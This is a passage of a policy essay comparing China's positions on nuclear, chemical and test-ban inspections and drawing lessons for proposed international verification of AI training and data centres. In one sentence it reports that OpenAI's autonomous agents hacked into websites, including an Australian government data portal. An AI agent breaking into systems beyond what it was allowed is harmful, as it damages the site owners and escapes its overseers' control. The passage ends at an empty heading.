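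The effect of China's alignment is hard to isolate because North Korea's nuclear tests of 2013, 2016 and 2017 would have damaged relations between the two countries and led to sanctions anyway. But the tests cannot explain China's 2022 veto, because North Korea was launching intercontinental missiles again and China had voted for sanctions over such launches in 2017.

The comparison is imperfect because China opposed a request for access to Iranian sites in 2020 but a penalty on North Korea in 2022. The Council has not voted on a new demand for inspections in North Korea since relations improved, so nobody knows whether China would now oppose what it supported in 2006.

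China's statements have not changed in step with its votes. In October 2026 its UN ambassador still told Iran to keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, although China had voted against every resolution pressing Iran for access. On North Korea, China has not formally challenged the UN sanctions since 2022, but it has gone quiet about their goal, denuclearization. Concern for each partner's feelings explains this difference better than any rule about inspection. A reminder is unlikely to offend Tehran, which says it does not want the bomb, but Pyongyang calls its nuclear status irreversible and would take the same reminder as an insult.

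## What China accepts at home and asks of other states

Iran and North Korea are both partners of China, so their cases alone cannot show whether China favours its friends or only exempts itself. China's own obligations help show whether it exempts itself, while its conduct over Iraq, Syria and Australia helps show whether its position depends on which state is involved.

### The list that China writes

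In September 1985 a Chinese delegate told the IAEA's general conference that China would place "some of its civilian nuclear installations" under safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported that the offer surprised the other delegates. The resulting agreement entered into force on 18 September 1989, and the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989) contains its text.

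China gives the agency a list of peaceful facilities and can add or remove facilities as it sees fit. The agency selects some of them and checks that nuclear material stays there. But China may take the material out by notifying the agency, and safeguards on it then end. The agency could not inspect the suspicious workshop described earlier if it were in China, unless China had put it on the list.

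| | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All nuclear material, with an exception for non-explosive military uses such as submarine fuel | Material in the civilian facilities that China lists and the IAEA selects |
| Who chooses the sites | Neither side: every facility with nuclear material counts | China writes the list and the IAEA picks from it |
| Removing material | Never for weapons; otherwise under agreed procedures | Whenever China gives notice |
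| Undeclared locations | Special inspections; also complementary access when Iran applied the Additional Protocol (2003–06 and 2016–21) | No duty to declare them, and no complementary access |
| National security | No general exclusion; managed access can protect sensitive details | Military sites are outside the agreement |
| Ending the agreement | Lasts while Iran belongs to the NPT | Either side may end it on six months' notice if it no longer serves its purpose |
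| Facilities under safeguards, 2019 | 21 | 3 |

China's agreement contains the clause that the Board invoked against Iran in 2022. If the Board finds it "essential and urgent", it can call on China to let inspectors verify that material has not left a selected facility, and it can report China if the problem is not resolved. China is unlikely ever to be reported, because it can lawfully remove the material first.

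The NPT's distinction between nuclear-weapon states and other states explains most of this gap. If an inspector found plutonium missing from a Chinese power plant, it might have gone into weapons, which the treaty allows China to have. Safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states were meant to reassure countries such as Japan that inspection would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The agency therefore has little reason to spend much of its budget in China.

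The facility counts in the last row come from the IAEA's *Annual Report for 2019* (2020). China's three facilities were a gas-cooled power reactor in Shandong, a small research reactor near Beijing and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi. Britain and France also had three each, while Russia and the United States had one each. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, had 125. On this measure, China was at least as open as the other four nuclear-weapon states.

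China has since lengthened its list. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in April 2026 that China had offered the agency 30 facilities. The ministry mentions power and research reactors, an enrichment plant and a fuel production line, but not reprocessing plants or fast reactors, which are the most useful for making plutonium. China also published its stock of civilian plutonium each year under a voluntary arrangement, but stopped after 2017.

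### An Additional Protocol without access

China brought its Additional Protocol into force on 28 March 2002, before any other nuclear-weapon state. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) compares its text with the IAEA's model. China removed all the articles on complementary access, including those on inspectors' methods and managed access, and the article on sampling across wide areas. China reports only activities conducted for or with states that have no nuclear weapons. It also left out the requirement to describe the buildings on its nuclear sites and the agency's right to ask it to confirm imports of listed equipment.

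The rest of China's protocol mainly provides a record of its nuclear dealings with other countries. Uribe and colleagues note that the agency often receives the same information from the other country. The protocol may help inspectors catch a foreign buyer who has concealed a purchase, but it does not let them visit anywhere in China.

The other four nuclear-weapon states had the same freedom. Russia made nearly the same deletions as China. Britain and France kept complementary access, though France dropped wide-area sampling and Britain limited it. The United States adopted the whole model but added an exclusion for places and information of "direct national security significance", which it may invoke without giving a reason. Uribe and colleagues point out that the United States could, in theory, use this exclusion to block complementary access entirely. Even so, three of the five accepted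 at least some visits that the NPT did not require of them.

China's protocol therefore reflects its choices as well as its legal status. In *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010), its foreign ministry supported making comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol universal. That would give inspectors types of access in other countries that China had deleted from its own version. This fits the self-exemption view well. A legalist can reply that the IAEA's model expressly lets nuclear-weapon states choose the measures they think useful against proliferation, and that China never promised more.

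China contributes to inspections elsewhere. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Chinese laboratories belong to the network that analyses samples for the agency, and that China has researched safeguards equipment and methods since 2007. Chinese scientists may therefore help to test other countries' declarations through sample analysis, which inspectors have very little occasion to use in China.

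### Inspectors in China's chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test because it exempts no class of members. China ratified it on 25 April 1997. Its members must declare plants that make or use certain chemicals and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

China had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). An earlier edition gave a total of 260 by June 2011, and an official Chinese report on the convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, gives 467 by the end of 2016. China therefore received about 38 inspections a year from June 2011 to the end of 2016, and about 29 a year from then to March 2025, a period that included the pandemic.

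These totals include visits that China wanted for its own reasons. Of the 467 inspections, 107 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces had abandoned in China. In 2016 there were 39 inspections, 11 for the Japanese weapons and 28 at industrial plants in ten provinces and cities. At one of those plants, inspectors took and analysed samples on site. China thus accepted sampling at home, a measure it had not named in its 2008 draft for North Korea.

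Routine inspections are intrusive, but they are limited to declared sites and announced in advance. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting plants that handle the more dangerous commercial chemicals and 120 hours' notice before visiting most others. China receives many visits largely because its chemical industry is enormous, so the number reflects the treaty's selection rules more than any Chinese enthusiasm for inspections. Still, a government determined to keep foreign inspectors out would probably not have joined the treaty.

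The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and that member cannot refuse, although it can protect sensitive equipment and papers. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. When China signed in January 1993, it warned that other states must not abuse this procedure to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons.

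No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, so China's acceptance of the convention's most intrusive rule remains untested. The United States has questioned in its compliance reports whether China has met all its obligations, but it has not used the procedure to check. It has also limited inspections of its own territory. Its implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate consented to ratification on the condition that samples stay in the country.

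### The search of the Yinhe

In July 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying the chemical-weapon ingredients thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Thiodiglycol can be used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride can be used to make mustard gas or nerve agents, but both also have ordinary industrial uses.

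American warships and aircraft shadowed the Yinhe, which waited in international waters for about three weeks while governments argued over where it could dock. China denied the charge and eventually agreed to a search at Dammam in Saudi Arabia. Chinese and Saudi officials searched the ship, with American specialists advising the Saudis. On 4 September, representatives of all three countries signed a report stating that the two chemicals were not on board.

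China demanded an apology and compensation. The United States refused, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources. The Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of behaving like a self-appointed world policeman.

The episode gives China good reason to distrust inspections based on intelligence. The Americans made a specific accusation and said they were certain, but they were wrong about the ship's cargo. China also consented to the search, which weakens any claim that it always refuses intrusion, but it insisted that China and the host country conduct the search, with the accuser in a supporting role.

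Sha Zukang, the diplomat who led the Chinese team at Dammam, has retold the story in Chinese interviews. State media present it as a national humiliation, and Chinese accounts often cite it as a reason for building the BeiDou satellite navigation system. According to these accounts, the Americans cut off the ship's GPS signal, though nobody has independently confirmed this. Chinese specialists have also cited the search when explaining China's refusal to join the American-led Proliferation Security Initiative.

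### Who could order inspectors to Lop Nur

Three years after the search, Sha led China's delegation in the final negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty would bind all members, nuclear-armed or not, and let inspectors examine up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. The obvious place to inspect in China was Lop Nur, where the country conducted its last announced test on 29 July 1996, while the talks were under way.

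In the negotiations, the United States favoured a rule like that of the chemical convention, under which a requested inspection would go ahead unless the treaty's executive council voted to stop it. China wanted to require a two-thirds vote of the council to approve an inspection. In August 1996 the two governments agreed on a threshold of 30 votes out of 51.

Under China's proposal an inspection would have needed 34 votes, so 18 members could have prevented it by voting no or abstaining. Under the final rule it takes 22. China's proposal was a high barrier but not a prohibitive one. The dispute procedure in the Iran deal, which China accepted in 2015, required five votes out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. That is slightly more than the test-ban treaty's 59 per cent and slightly less than the 67 per cent China had asked for. (The comparison flatters China a little, because the five Western members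 of the Iran commission could reach the threshold together.)

In negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China objected to inspections triggered by one country's satellites or other national intelligence. It wanted requests to rest on data from the treaty's own monitoring network. It proposed adding satellites and electromagnetic pulse sensors to that network, which would have made every member less dependent on American data, but other governments thought this too expensive. The final text lets a state cite its own technical evidence if it collected that evidence in line with international law. When China signed, it declared that it opposed the use of espionage or human informants to infringe its sovereignty.

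The IAEA's November 2011 report on Iran's suspected weapons research relied partly on information from more than ten member states, and China voted for the resolution that followed. China therefore accepted national intelligence as part of the case for questioning Iran, although it had tried to keep such intelligence from triggering an inspection of its own test site.

The search of the Yinhe may partly explain why China wanted a higher barrier to inspections in 1996 than it had accepted in the chemical convention, which it signed before the search. But China had already resisted intrusive challenge inspections while negotiating that convention, and it ratified it after the search, so the search seems to have strengthened an existing suspicion. The sites also differed, since a visit to Lop Nur could reveal far more about China's nuclear deterrent than a visit to a chemical plant.

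China has done some of the practical work that the test-ban treaty requires. Its foreign ministry says China has been the second-largest contributor to the treaty organisation's budget since 2020 and has helped negotiate the manual for on-site inspections. China committed to building 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory, and lists six of the stations as certified. This work does not open Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, to inspection. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires both China and the United States to ratify it.

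### Laboratories in Wuhan and Maryland

No treaty gave inspectors a right to enter China to search for the origin of COVID-19, so access depended on China's consent. In early 2021 China admitted an international team convened with the World Health Organization, which visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology for a few hours. In July it rejected a plan for a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, said the plan showed disrespect for common sense and arrogance towards science.

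China broke no inspection treaty by refusing the audits, as a defender of the legal-principle view could fairly point out. The following month, however, its ambassador in Geneva asked the World Health Organization to investigate Fort Detrick, a US Army biological research site in Maryland, where no treaty gave inspectors a right of entry either. The request may have been mainly a retort to American accusations, which would make it poor evidence of settled policy. But it is difficult to find a legal rule that would justify both the refusal and the request.

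### Iraq: inspectors and sanctions together

The Security Council's resolutions on Iraq combined inspection with penalties more fully than its later resolutions on Iran or North Korea. On 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, China voted for Resolution 687, which kept Iraq under an oil embargo until it disarmed under international supervision. Inspectors could also designate sites that Iraq had not declared. Resolution 707, adopted that August, extended their access to any site, record or person.

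Iraq formally accepted Resolution 687, though it had little choice after losing a war. Cooperating also served China's interests, as it was trying to escape the diplomatic isolation that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China had sold Iraq weapons in the 1980s but did not protect it from the inspectors.

By the late 1990s China was less willing to support pressure. In October 1997 it abstained on Resolution 1134, which threatened a travel ban on Iraqi officials who obstructed inspectors. After Iraq escalated its obstruction by ordering American inspectors out of the country, China joined a unanimous vote on 12 November to impose the ban. Its vote counts against the view that China accepts inspection terms but consistently opposes penalties.

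In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after the chief inspector reported that it was not cooperating. A few weeks later American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. These events are a precedent for Iran's present fear that inspectors' findings will help its enemies choose targets.

A year later, Resolution 1284 created a new inspectorate and offered to suspend the embargo if Iraq cooperated with it. China abstained on 17 December 1999, as did Russia, France and Malaysia. The Council had argued largely about when and how to suspend the sanctions, rather than whether inspectors should return. A Chinese state oil company had signed a contract in 1997 to develop Iraq's al-Ahdab field, but could not properly do so under the embargo. China may have abstained because it wanted a faster end to sanctions,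 because it wanted to protect its oil company's interests, or for both reasons.

China then supported the toughest inspection demand of all when it voted for Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. The resolution declared Iraq in breach and gave it a final chance to comply. It allowed inspectors to go anywhere without notice and to take Iraqi scientists abroad for interviews. After the vote, China, France and Russia stated that the resolution did not authorise an automatic use of force.

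The Al-Ahdab oil project was still on hold, so commercial interest in Iraq did not decide China's vote. Relations with Washington may have influenced it, as the two countries had drawn closer after the attacks of 11 September 2001. China could also reasonably see inspection as the last alternative to an invasion. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway, while inspectors were still at work and had found no active weapons programme. Chinese diplomats who now argue that inspection resolutions can lead to war can reasonably cite Iraq as an example.

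### Syria in 2011

China opposed referring Syria to the Security Council while still supporting resolutions that pressed Iran. In September 2007 Israel had bombed a building in the Syrian desert at Dair Alzour. Syria cleared the wreckage and built over the site. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found traces of processed uranium. Syria then refused to cooperate further over the site or to allow access to three other places that might be connected to it. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared.

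On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions. China voted against, along with Russia, Pakistan, Venezuela, Ecuador and Azerbaijan. China and Russia later questioned whether the Council should discuss a facility that no longer existed. The Council took no action.

Their argument applied better to the destroyed reactor than to the three places inspectors still wanted to see. The agency had not requested a special inspection, the strongest request it can make, so Syria, unlike North Korea in 1993, had not refused one. But a state that secretly builds a reactor and levels the site after a bombing has not settled the matter with the agency, and the Board can report non-compliance even when the reactor no longer exists.

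The collapse of the Iran deal and China's later rivalry with Washington probably do not explain all of its resistance, because some of it came before either. Syria was also a much less important partner to China than to Russia. The war in Libya is a more likely influence. In March 2011 China abstained on the resolution that authorised force there, and by June it was criticising NATO for going beyond the mandate. A few months later it began vetoing resolutions on Syria's civil conflict.

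In November 2011 China voted for a Board resolution expressing concern about Iran's suspected weapons research. The enforcement-limits view can explain why China treated this resolution differently from the one on Syria, since only the Syrian text contained a referral, but it cannot explain why China had supported Iran's referral in 2006.

### Submarines, sea water and Pakistan's reactors

Because of the nuclear-powered submarines planned under AUKUS, China has since 2021 demanded more scrutiny of Australia than of almost any other country. The standard safeguards agreement lets a non-nuclear-weapon state take nuclear material out of ordinary inspection while the material powers a submarine. The state must first arrange with the IAEA how long this will last and what the state will report.

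In a letter to the IAEA on 29 October 2021, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, China said that existing safeguards could not effectively cover the transferred reactors and fuel. It proposed a special committee, open to all the agency's members, to recommend what to do.

The concern is reasonable, because no state without nuclear weapons has yet used the exemption and the uranium in a submarine's core could supply several bombs. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, who has no interest in advancing China's case, warned in 2021 that other states might copy the arrangement to put uranium beyond inspectors' reach. The committee has a precedent too, since an open committee of members drafted the standard safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971.

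China's further conditions are harder to justify as support for inspection. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States, Britain and Australia should not proceed until all states agree, and the IAEA's staff should not even consult them about safeguards for the submarines. The agency would obtain inspection terms through such consultation, so under China's proposal any government could block those terms by withholding its agreement. China seems more interested in stopping the project than in having Australia inspected. In September 2022 it submitted a draft resolution making its case to the IAEA's general conference, then withdrew it for lack of support.

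China has been gentler with South Korea, also a US ally, which announced plans with Washington for nuclear-powered submarines in November 2025. China asks Seoul and Washington to "practice prudence" and manage safeguards properly. South Korea has no submarine fuel yet, so China has less to object to, but the difference in tone is large. China's report does not mention the nuclear submarine being developed by Brazil, a fellow member of the BRICS group. Brazil plans to use its own low-enriched uranium, which is technically different from weapons-grade fuel supplied from abroad, and its submarine would come under China's proposed committee.

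In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern through its chair and did not refer the matter to the Security Council. No member, including China, forced a vote. This suggests that China does not always seek more inspection of US allies, since the case gave it an excellent opportunity to do so.

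China's dealings with Japan are clearer evidence that it will demand intrusive measures from a US ally. When Japan began releasing treated water from the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant in August 2023, China banned Japanese seafood and insisted on international monitoring with independent sampling. Japan agreed in September 2024 to let other countries' experts take part under the IAEA, and Chinese specialists collected samples the following month. The dispute was about environmental safety, and China could claim to be directly affected. Still, China insisted on sampling in Japan, though it had not pressed North Korea to accept sampling in writing.

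China gives Pakistan, its closest nuclear customer, easier terms. The IAEA listed nine Pakistani facilities under safeguards in 2019, including six power reactors that Chinese companies had built or were building. China requires inspection of the reactors it supplies but has not made sales conditional on inspection of the rest of Pakistan's nuclear industry, including the plants that serve its weapons programme.

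Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, has generally required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. China joined in 2004 and says that the reactors it has since supplied to Pakistan fall under earlier contracts. The United States weakened the same rule in 2008, when it persuaded the group to exempt India. Both governments required less of a country they wanted as a partner, so China is hardly unusual in this, though its position is no more principled as a result.

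### Where China draws the line

At home, China accepts routine inspection of declared civilian plants, including sampling, but resists access to undeclared or military sites, especially when another country's intelligence prompts the request. Yet it voted to impose that kind of access on Iraq and North Korea. The NPT does not require China to accept full nuclear safeguards, but this exemption does not explain China's position in the test-ban talks, where every member would have had the same duties.

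China's support for some inspections and resistance to others is better explained by which state is being inspected, though there are exceptions, than by a wish to exempt itself, since none of these inspections would take place in China. China wanted sampling at Fukushima and stricter terms for Australia, and it asked little of Pakistan. But it let South Korea's experiments pass in 2004, and it voted for intrusive inspections of Iraq while a Chinese company held an oil contract there. Its preference for its own partners over those of the United States has been clearest in the past decade, as rivalry with Washington has grown.

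In the table, "no prediction" means that a case does not test the view, and "partly" means that the view needs an additional assumption.

| Case | Legal-principle | Self-exemption | Alignment | Enforcement-limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol without access, 2002 | Explains | Explains | No prediction | No prediction |
| Chemical inspections in China | Explains | Fails | No prediction | Explains |
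| High barrier to test-ban inspections, 1996 | Partly: the treaty was still being drafted | Explains | Partly: China distrusted US intelligence | No prediction |
| Wuhan audits refused, Fort Detrick inquiry sought, 2021 | Fails | Explains | Partly: it explains only the request about Fort Detrick | No prediction |
| Inspections and embargo on Iraq, 1991 | Explains | Explains | Partly: China wanted better relations with Washington | Fails |
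| Abstention on new inspectorate for Iraq, 1999 | Partly: China disputed the terms | Fails | Partly: China had an oil contract | Explains |
| Unrestricted access to Iraq, 2002 | Explains | Explains | Partly: relations with Washington had improved | Explains |
| Access order and sanctions on North Korea, 2006 | Explains | Explains | Partly: the nuclear test had angered China | Fails |
| Vote against referring Syria, 2011 | Fails | Fails | Partly: Syria was a minor partner | Explains |
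| Vote against access to two Iranian sites, 2020 | Fails | Fails | Explains | Fails |
| Demands over Australia's submarines, since 2021 | Partly: the gap is real, but China opposes consultation | Explains | Explains | No prediction |
| Reactor sales to Pakistan without full safeguards | Partly: China cites earlier contracts | Fails | Explains | No prediction |

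## What the record implies for AI rules aimed at third states

No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors the right to check what a country's AI developers are training. Researchers have proposed such treaties, often borrowing from nuclear inspection. The United States and China lead in AI, but an agreement between them would not be enough, because a developer in a third state could eventually catch up and exceed any limit they set. Such a treaty would therefore need China's support for inspections in third states, as the nuclear regime did. Nobody has yet asked China to vote on opening a foreign data centre to inspectors, so any forecast of its vote is an inference from nuclear cases.

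### Who would inspect whom

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The coalition would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need its approval and monitoring, but smaller ones would not.

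These thresholds are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The coalition would also make owners keep any group of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) in a monitored facility. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days and the upper one in about five years.

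The members' intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, power consumption, informants and challenge inspections to search for chips. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips so they could tell whether someone was training a new model or only running an existing one. A technical body would coordinate the work, and the United States and China could each check independently.

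An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The main text, which summarises a longer draft treaty, gives no voting rule for a disputed visit. If both countries had to agree, China could block a visit to a partner's data centre, and the United States could do the same for an ally.

A state that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and then sanctions. Members could then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" that state's work, which could cover sabotage or an air strike, though Scher and colleagues name neither. States that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for all this, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

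Belfield's (2024) proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies more on commercial pressure. Each government would regulate its own developers, requiring risk assessments before large training runs, reports on how data centres use their chips, and safety tests before release. An International AI Agency would monitor these regimes and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regime. A country could presumably still turn inspectors away, but it would risk losing its chip supply. Cutting off that supply would not require a sanctions vote, but someone would still have to decide when to withdraw certification.

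Belfield's scheme could begin without China. The agency would grow out of a network of government safety institutes, and the 11 members Belfield lists include the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build the most advanced systems together, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. The scheme is plausible because few companies make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers.

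China's record suggests that if it stayed outside the rules, a country that lost access to American chips could turn to it instead. China kept buying Iranian oil in defiance of American sanctions, and by 2025 it accounted for nearly all of North Korea's official trade. At present it might have little to offer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending export controls at the time, so he had a reason to make the gap sound large. If he is right, the pressure that Belfield relies on would work for some years but weaken as Chinese chips improved.

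### Talks without inspectors

Actual negotiations are nowhere near either proposal. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first exchange on AI between Chinese and American officials in September 2026, during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither government's announcement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provides for verification.

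The United States and China have not publicly agreed on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel between the two governments. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents like these broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a channel to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

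Bessent described the American aims in a speech that the Treasury released on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also described the incident channel as a way for either country to alert the other promptly. These measures all rely on each government's account of its own systems, so they are closer to a nuclear hotline than to a nuclear safeguards agreement.

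Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a written agreement would be very hard to check, because an inspector would have to establish who had really made a decision inside a military command. Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes Washington, for now, at least as large an obstacle to an AI inspectorate as Beijing.

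China and the United States confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. As late as 24 November, a picture caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the round as scheduled for that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. The article with that caption, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a step towards common rules, though still a long way from inspecting a third state. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

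### Equal rights and exclusive groups

China set out its general position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It said that every country, whatever its size, strength or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they sell it. China opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, as well as technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, and it supported discussing an international institution under the United Nations. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters.

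China has kept to these themes while talking to Washington. On 13 November 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue on AI and opposed turning technology into a matter of security and politics (VOV, *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI*, 2026). Six days later Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). An obligation to keep AI under human control could justify inspections, but Xi did not propose them.

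Belfield's chip agreement would clash with nearly all of these principles if China were outside it, because a group led by the United States would decide which countries could buy the means to develop AI. The superintelligence agreement fits better, because its limits would apply to everyone, but China would have to explain why two governments should decide for the rest. China's state-linked commentators want to appear more inclusive than that. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, calls for more countries to have a voice in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

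China has supported limits on a particular country despite its stated belief in equal rights. It has long upheld the right of every NPT member to peaceful nuclear energy, but it voted for six Security Council resolutions between 2006 and 2010 demanding that Iran suspend enrichment, and it backed the 2015 deal that capped enrichment. The AI principles probably leave China as much room to support such limits. However, a host country could cite them to refuse inspectors, and China would find that argument awkward to reject publicly.

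The same commentary argues that the two governments should agree on which AI incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and how to deal with a side that fails to report. The last point suggests that China may not always avoid penalties, though the commentary is not an official negotiating position. China may also expect such a rule to bind the United States first, because AI incidents at American companies prompted much of the recent alarm.

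### An invented case: the 100-megawatt data centre

Suppose a country that is friendly with China and not allied with the United States has joined a hypothetical agreement that bans new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It has declared a 100-megawatt data centre for running existing models. The centre's pattern of power use and a tip from an employee suggest that someone is training a new model there above the limit. Inspectors ask to enter, and the government refuses.

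Inspectors would have to arrive quickly. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the centre could run about 70,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would together do 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten hours. If inspectors had to wait 24 days after requesting access, as the 2015 Iran deal allowed, the operator could do nearly 60 times the permitted amount of computation before they entered the building. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield calls a standard for additional scrutiny, a run of that size would take about six weeks, and inspectors could arrive about halfway through.

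The legal basis for inspections is clear if the host country has joined the agreement. If it never joined, inspectors would probably need an order from the Security Council, which China could veto. China voted for such orders on Iraq, North Korea and Iran, but those responded to invasions, missiles and nuclear programmes. The Council would have to accept that an AI training run also threatened international peace, at a time when the American president calls the technology "almost completely good".

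China would be more likely to accept inspectors from an international agency than American officials, judging by its refusal to join the Proliferation Security Initiative. The source of the suspicion would also matter. If the tip had reached the agency through American intelligence, Chinese diplomats would remember the Yinhe, the ship on which searchers failed to find the chemicals that the United States had been certain were there. They would have less to object to if the power readings came from a meter that the agency had installed with the host's agreement.

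The host state might have a good reason to refuse inspection, because banks and hospitals could be renting computers in the same building and inspectors who examined the chips might see their data. A nuclear inspector can accept a cover over a machine, but it's harder to check what chips are doing without seeing customers' work. If China wanted to support the host, it could ask for privacy protections before any visit, and that request may be justified.

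Suppose the next step is a vote by the agreement's seven-member committee, which includes China, and four votes are enough to open the data centre to inspectors. China could vote no and still lose. If the host kept refusing, the agreement would cut off its supply of new chips. The four views predict different conduct, and each entry below is inferred from one view alone.

| Question for China | Legal-principle | Self-exemption | Alignment | Enforcement-limits |
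|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a member have to admit the inspectors? | Yes | Yes | Sides with the host | Yes |
| Should the Security Council order a non-member to admit them? | Yes, if it lawfully finds a threat to peace | Yes | No | Yes, without sanctions |
| Who should inspect? | The body named in the treaty | Anyone, if the same power cannot reach China | A body that Washington does not dominate | The body named in the treaty |
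| How does China vote on access? | For | For | Against, or abstains | For |
| Does China accept the agreed penalty? | Yes | Unclear | No | No |

China's votes since 2020 point towards the alignment column. In June 2020 it opposed a request for access to two sites in Iran, even though the request carried no penalty and Iran, a partner, was applying the Additional Protocol. The host in the invented case is also a partner that has accepted inspection in a treaty, so the best guess is that China would vote against the visit. It would probably offer a procedural reason and call for dialogue between the host and the agency. If the centre were in Australia or Japan, China would be more likely to demand the visit, as it demanded independent sampling at Fukushima.

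There is a serious argument that China would instead support the visit, because a model trained in secret might attack China's own power grid or banks. China never had much to fear from an Iranian bomb, so North Korea is the better comparison. Its weapons damaged China's security directly, and China voted for sanctions after each North Korean nuclear test. On this argument, China would oppose the visit only if it thought the danger exaggerated, so its vote might depend heavily on whether Chinese scientists, using their own evidence, believed that the model was dangerous.

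### When the tenant is Chinese or American

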